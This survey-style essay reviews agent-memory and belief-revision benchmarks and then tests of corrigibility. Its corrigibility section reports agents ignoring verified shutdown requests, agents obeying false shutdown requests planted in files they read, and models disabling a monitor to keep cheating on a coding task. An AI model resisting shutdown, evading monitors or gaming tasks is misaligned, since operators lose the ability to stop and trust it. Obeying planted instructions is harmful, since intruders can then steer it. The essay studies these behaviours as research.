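*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) compares Bayesian updating with a simpler rule, which is to believe the latest statement. Singh's system assigns probabilities to the possible values of each attribute, such as Alice's preferred way to travel. On 385 questions about three long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, a language-model judge marked 69.6% of the system's answers correct. The judge marked 72.5% correct when Singh replaced the Bayesian step with the simpler rule. The two versions scored almost the same on a stricter measure based on shared words.

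This is partly because LoCoMo contains few conflicting statements and partly because the system treated every statement as equally reliable. If a statement has reliability $r$ and there are $n$ possible values, Singh's rule multiplies the probability of the stated value by $r$ and that of each other value by $(1-r)/(n-1)$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the assistant gives trains a probability of 0.95 and planes 0.05, and a message says that Alice prefers planes. At a fixed reliability of 0.99, the probability of planes rises to 0.84, so the assistant ends up believing the latest statement. At a reliability of 0.6, it rises only to about 0.07.

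Singh then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, with lower estimates for words such as "maybe" and higher ones for words such as "confirmed". The new test had 60 invented scenarios of five kinds, and the system had to give the current value of an attribute. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Scenario | Latest statement | Most frequent statement | Language model reading everything | Bayesian, with reliability |
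|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value stays the same, amid noise | 42 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Reliable and unreliable statements disagree | 25 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| The value changes cleanly | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| The value changed recently | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Confident statements are false, hedged ones true | 42 | 50 | 17 | 0 |

The Bayesian system averaged 100% on the first four kinds of scenario, while relying on the latest statement averaged 67%. Singh wrote those scenarios so that confident statements were true, and the perfect score therefore shows that the method works when its assumption holds. That assumption is doubtful for preferences. Alice might say "I suppose I don't really care about emissions any more" and mean it, but the system would discount her remark because she hedged.

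False statements can also be worded confidently, and those that began with words such as "Confirmed" received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability based on its source, regardless of wording. With a cap of 0.2 on untrusted sources, 50 false statements could not overturn a belief based on four statements from trusted sources. But a cap of 0.3 also weakened true corrections from the sources it applied to, and accuracy on the conflict scenarios fell from 100% to 54% on average.

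The rule makes this worse because, when there are only two possible values, a reliability below 0.5 makes a statement count as evidence for the opposite value. If Alice wrote from a borrowed phone that her assistant rated below 0.5, telling it that she prefers planes would make it more confident that she prefers trains. A source of unknown quality should have little weight, and there is no good reason to give it negative weight.

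### Finding the defeater

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can reason with arguments that defeat one another. The benchmark has 1,440 problems across twelve tasks, all in the ASPIC+ argumentation framework, and a program checks every answer. The 18 models tested did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, completely solving 82.4% of the problems.

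The model did worst at finding where the support for a rejected claim fails and which defeaters are responsible. It solved 57.5% of these problems completely, although its average score for partly correct answers was 93.6 out of 100. It also did better when the problem ranked arguments by their last uncertain step (92.9%) than by their weakest step (71.8%), which is the ranking Pollock and Gillies use. An assistant that finds most of the defeaters can still reach the wrong conclusion, because missing just one may restore a belief about Alice.

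Real conversations are harder than ArgGYM's problems in one respect, because they don't come with stated rules and labelled conflicts. Alice only mentions her ear, so the assistant has to recognise that this is relevant to her bookings.

Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on fresh problems of the same kinds, and its success rate on new ones rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The gain was much larger on tasks that require changing a set of arguments, such as making a claim acceptable (24.4% to 80.0%), than on tasks that require working out what follows from the arguments as they stand (16.4% to 26.6%).

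The training did not carry over to Belief-R, a 2024 benchmark by Wilie and colleagues that tests whether models withdraw an earlier conclusion when new evidence warrants it. Models of that time did poorly on it. Qwen3.5-4B almost never withdrew a conclusion before or after training, and its score stayed at about 50%. Qwen3.5-4B is small, so the best current models may do much better.

### Consistent opinions

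Other tests measure how stable a model's expressed values are. Gupta and colleagues drew nearly 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's accounts of public controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. Another language model scores the agreement between the two answers from 0 to 100. Refusing both prompts counts as 100, and refusing only one counts as 50.

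Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 68.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3, while GPT-4o scored 24.6 and GPT-5's chat model 19.5. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but in their own data, refusals seem to have had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4's score. It refused both prompts in 2.4% of pairs and one prompt in 8.7%, and excluding these pairs leaves an average of about 69, almost the same. Answers saying there was too little information, which made up nearly a quarter of its responses, may explain more. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current ones.

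A low score doesn't necessarily mean unstable values. Each prompt contains an instruction to defend a given view, so a model that defends both views may just be following instructions. It could write equally good essays for and against flying and still correctly predict that Alice wants a train. The benchmark also provides no new evidence between the two prompts, so it can't test whether a model changes its views for good reasons.

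### Tests of corrigibility

The memory tests measure whether an assistant updates its answers as its user changes. They give the assistant no reason or way to prevent a correction, so when the agents in *HabitusMem* ignored a retraction, they failed to follow an instruction but showed no sign of resisting correction.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when told to. It inserts shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gives the agents a tool for checking that a request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest failure rate for any single model was 11.7%. Doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain all of these failures, since 61% of those in the developers' sessions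 came after the tool had confirmed the request as genuine.

Without the tool, the agents had to judge requests by their text, and Biyani and colleagues also planted false requests in files that the agents read. On the second coding benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored 4% of genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. Claude Fable 5 obeyed one planted request but ignored 23% of genuine ones. An intruder can stop an assistant that accepts every input as easily as its operators can. Checking the sender reduces the conflict between obeying genuine requests and resisting false ones, which supports deciding who may correct what before judging whether a correction is plausible.

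These agents could refuse a request, but the test does not measure whether they would stop people from making one. Hudson's experiment, in which models could disable a monitor, does measure that, but those models were protecting their chance to cheat on a coding task. No known published test lets an assistant hide a charge from its user to protect a belief about what the user wants.

### Untested claims about values

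The closest thing to a test of Alice's ear infection is a set of ten cases in *HabitusMem*. In one, a user who has bought jasmine tea says it was a birthday present for a sister, and later asks what to buy for themselves. The purchase is then no evidence of the user's own taste, and the answer key marks a recommendation of jasmine tea as wrong. One agent got none of the ten cases right, and the other got one. But the user had already said they were enjoying jasmine tea, which independently supported the recommendation, so the agents' answers were reasonable. A fair test would leave out the remark about enjoying the tea.

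Nobody has measured whether assistants can tell a misreading from a change of mind. *HabitusMem* has no status label for a belief that was wrong from the start. If Alice said "I've never cared about emissions", the writer could drop the belief or mark it as superseded, but marking it as superseded would imply that she once cared. A test could give two assistants the same history, tell one "I've never cared" and the other "I don't care any more", and then ask each whether last year's offsets were worth buying.

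No one has compared logical and probabilistic methods on preferences, either. Singh compared Bayesian updating with simple rules and with a language model that reads everything, but not with revision by an entrenchment ranking. Park did not test Kumiho against a Bayesian memory on changing preferences. The two methods give different answers when Alice contradicts a long record of bookings, so that would be the case to test.

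Both benchmarks used for *HabitusMem* fix the users' preferences in advance, so an assistant can discover or miss them but can't change them. Measuring whether an assistant has talked people out of a value would require real users, a record of what they wanted before they used it, and a comparison group who never used it.
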